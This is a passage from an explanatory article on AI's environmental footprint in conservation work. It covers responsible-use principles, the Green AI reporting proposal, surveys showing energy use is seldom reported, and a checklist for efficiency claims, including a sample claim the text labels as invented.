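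The panel worries as much about fairness as about energy. Elite universities, governments and technology companies in the Global North hold most of the computing power, while much of the world's intact nature is in the Global South. Reynolds and colleagues also fear that funders will favour AI projects for their novelty and neglect fieldwork. Efficient models would help with the unequal access to computing power but do little to protect funding for fieldwork. The panel suggests that the conservation community adopt a code of practice on sustainability, but does not draft one.

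*Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026), a preprint from July, comes closer to a code. It sets out seven principles, adapted from a 2021 framework for surveillance technology such as drones and camera traps:

- recognise social impacts
- use AI according to necessity and proportionality
- evaluate impacts on people
- seek meaningful consent
- ensure transparency and accountability
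- respect rights and vulnerabilities
- protect privacy, data sovereignty and intellectual property.

The preprint lists the environmental footprint of AI's infrastructure among the challenges, but none of its seven principles specifically addresses it. The closest is necessity and proportionality. Proportionality means that a tool's harm should not be excessive for the good it does. A few kilograms of CO2 for a city's bird survey would easily meet that standard, and so would twice as much, so proportionality rarely helps to choose between two bird classifiers.

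A necessity test could give efficiency more weight, depending on how strictly we read it. In human-rights law, a measure is usually necessary only if no less harmful one would achieve the aim. Applied to energy, this is the same as the tie-break rule. If a threshold at 50 kHz separates two bat species as well as a neural network does, the network isn't necessary. On a looser reading, all that matters is whether the project needs AI at all. The Gothenburg survey clearly did, with more than 10,000 hours of sound to go through, but we can't tell from that which model it should have used.

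### Reporting cost with accuracy

These rules work only if people know what resources the models use. In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report the resources behind a result as routinely as its accuracy. They were responding to an estimated 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018 in the computation used for the largest AI training runs. They called research that gets better results by using massive computing power "Red AI", and research that gets new results without increasing the computation "Green AI". They considered Red AI valuable and did not want to ban it, but they wanted efficiency to count as an achievement too, partly so that a student with only a laptop could still publish good work.

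They estimate the cost of a result, R, as:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments, each of which trains the model again. Halving all three cuts the cost to an eighth. The formula is approximate, and Schwartz and colleagues point out that it omits the number of passes through the data. That omission partly explains why Fergus's energy use fell by less than his training data did.

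Schwartz and colleagues proposed that researchers report the number of arithmetic operations, which is the same in every laboratory. They rejected carbon emissions because these depend on the local grid, and electricity use and running time because these depend on the hardware. The operation count is a fair way to compare designs, but tests by del Rey and colleagues showed that it can be a poor guide to how much energy a model will use. A conservation project needs an energy measurement from the kind of device it owns, preferably with the operation count beside it.

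In 2019 few AI researchers paid attention to efficiency. Schwartz and colleagues recorded what each of 60 papers from three leading conferences claimed as its main contribution. Between 75% and 90% of the papers, depending on the conference, aimed for accuracy. Only 10% of the papers at the language conference and 20% at the computer vision conference argued for a new result on efficiency.

Conservation papers report energy use somewhat better for edge devices. Half of the 82 edge-device studies that Vuilliomenet and colleagues reviewed gave energy figures, but fewer than a third described when the device wakes and sleeps, which is needed to predict its battery life. Designers of battery-powered devices have to think about energy, so reporting is probably rarer for models that run on office computers. Gascoyne and Lomas complain that bioacoustics papers seldom give training times. They also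 direct readers to a guide to energy trackers, but give no energy figure for their own model.

Journals could change this by asking for the figures. Ammar and colleagues want more transparency about energy and water use, and they say journals should be responsible for reporting standards and verification. Their article appeared in the British Ecological Society's *Journal of Applied Ecology*, where several of them are editors, so the idea has support among the journal's editors. But the article does not itself set a submission rule, and no survey appears to have counted how many conservation journals have one.

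For *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?*, Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people at ten organisations in the Netherlands in 2024. Nine of the 11 had put business efficiency first when adopting AI. Only one monitored AI's environmental effects, and six reported doing nothing to reduce them. The team recruited this small sample mostly through personal and company contacts, which would tend to attract people interested in the subject, so the typical company may have done even less.

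### What an efficiency claim must state

Vuilliomenet and colleagues propose that researchers using edge devices report at least the parts and their prices, the energy used in each operating state, the model's size and number format, the recording schedule, the accuracy in the field, and the rules for keeping or deleting data. This is enough information for someone to rebuild the device, but a claim that one model is more efficient than another needs more.

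| What to state | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The task, the species and the source of the test data | DrongoNet-Micro did no better than guessing on an unfamiliar collection |
| The rival model and version, run on the same data and device | Gascoyne and Lomas compared their training time with that of a network built for a much larger task |
| Precision and recall for each species, with the number of examples | An average can hide a species that the model never recognises |
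| The device, software and number format | One network's energy use varied 2.6-fold on the same type of graphics card |
| Energy per image or per second of sound, and how it was measured | The bat detector's 54 million inferences left out the spectrograms |
| Energy for the final training run, for experiments and for any pretrained model | The final runs produced only 15% of Olmo 3's emissions |
| Hours of labelling and checking | The lemur study took ten hours of labelling and about as long again to check the model's output |

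A claim about carbon must also include the carbon intensity of the electricity used. If the claim counts a share of the training, it must include the number of uses across which the developers divided that training.

A complete claim can still be short, as in this invented example: "On 10,000 three-second clips from 12 sites that we did not use in training, our detector found 91% of the 600 bellbird calls and BirdNET 2.4 found 93%, both with a precision of 90%. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, our detector used 0.4 joules per clip and BirdNET used 2.8 joules, measured at the power input and including the spectrogram and idle time. Training took 0.3 kWh, experiments took 4 kWh, and labelling took 25 hours." A reader could repeat the test, and a project could decide, based on its battery capacity and how many missed calls it can tolerate, whether two more percentage points of recall justify the extra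 energy.

For a device that filters its recordings in the field, the claim should also include what the device deletes and at what score, because the filtering is irreversible, as Vuilliomenet and colleagues stress.
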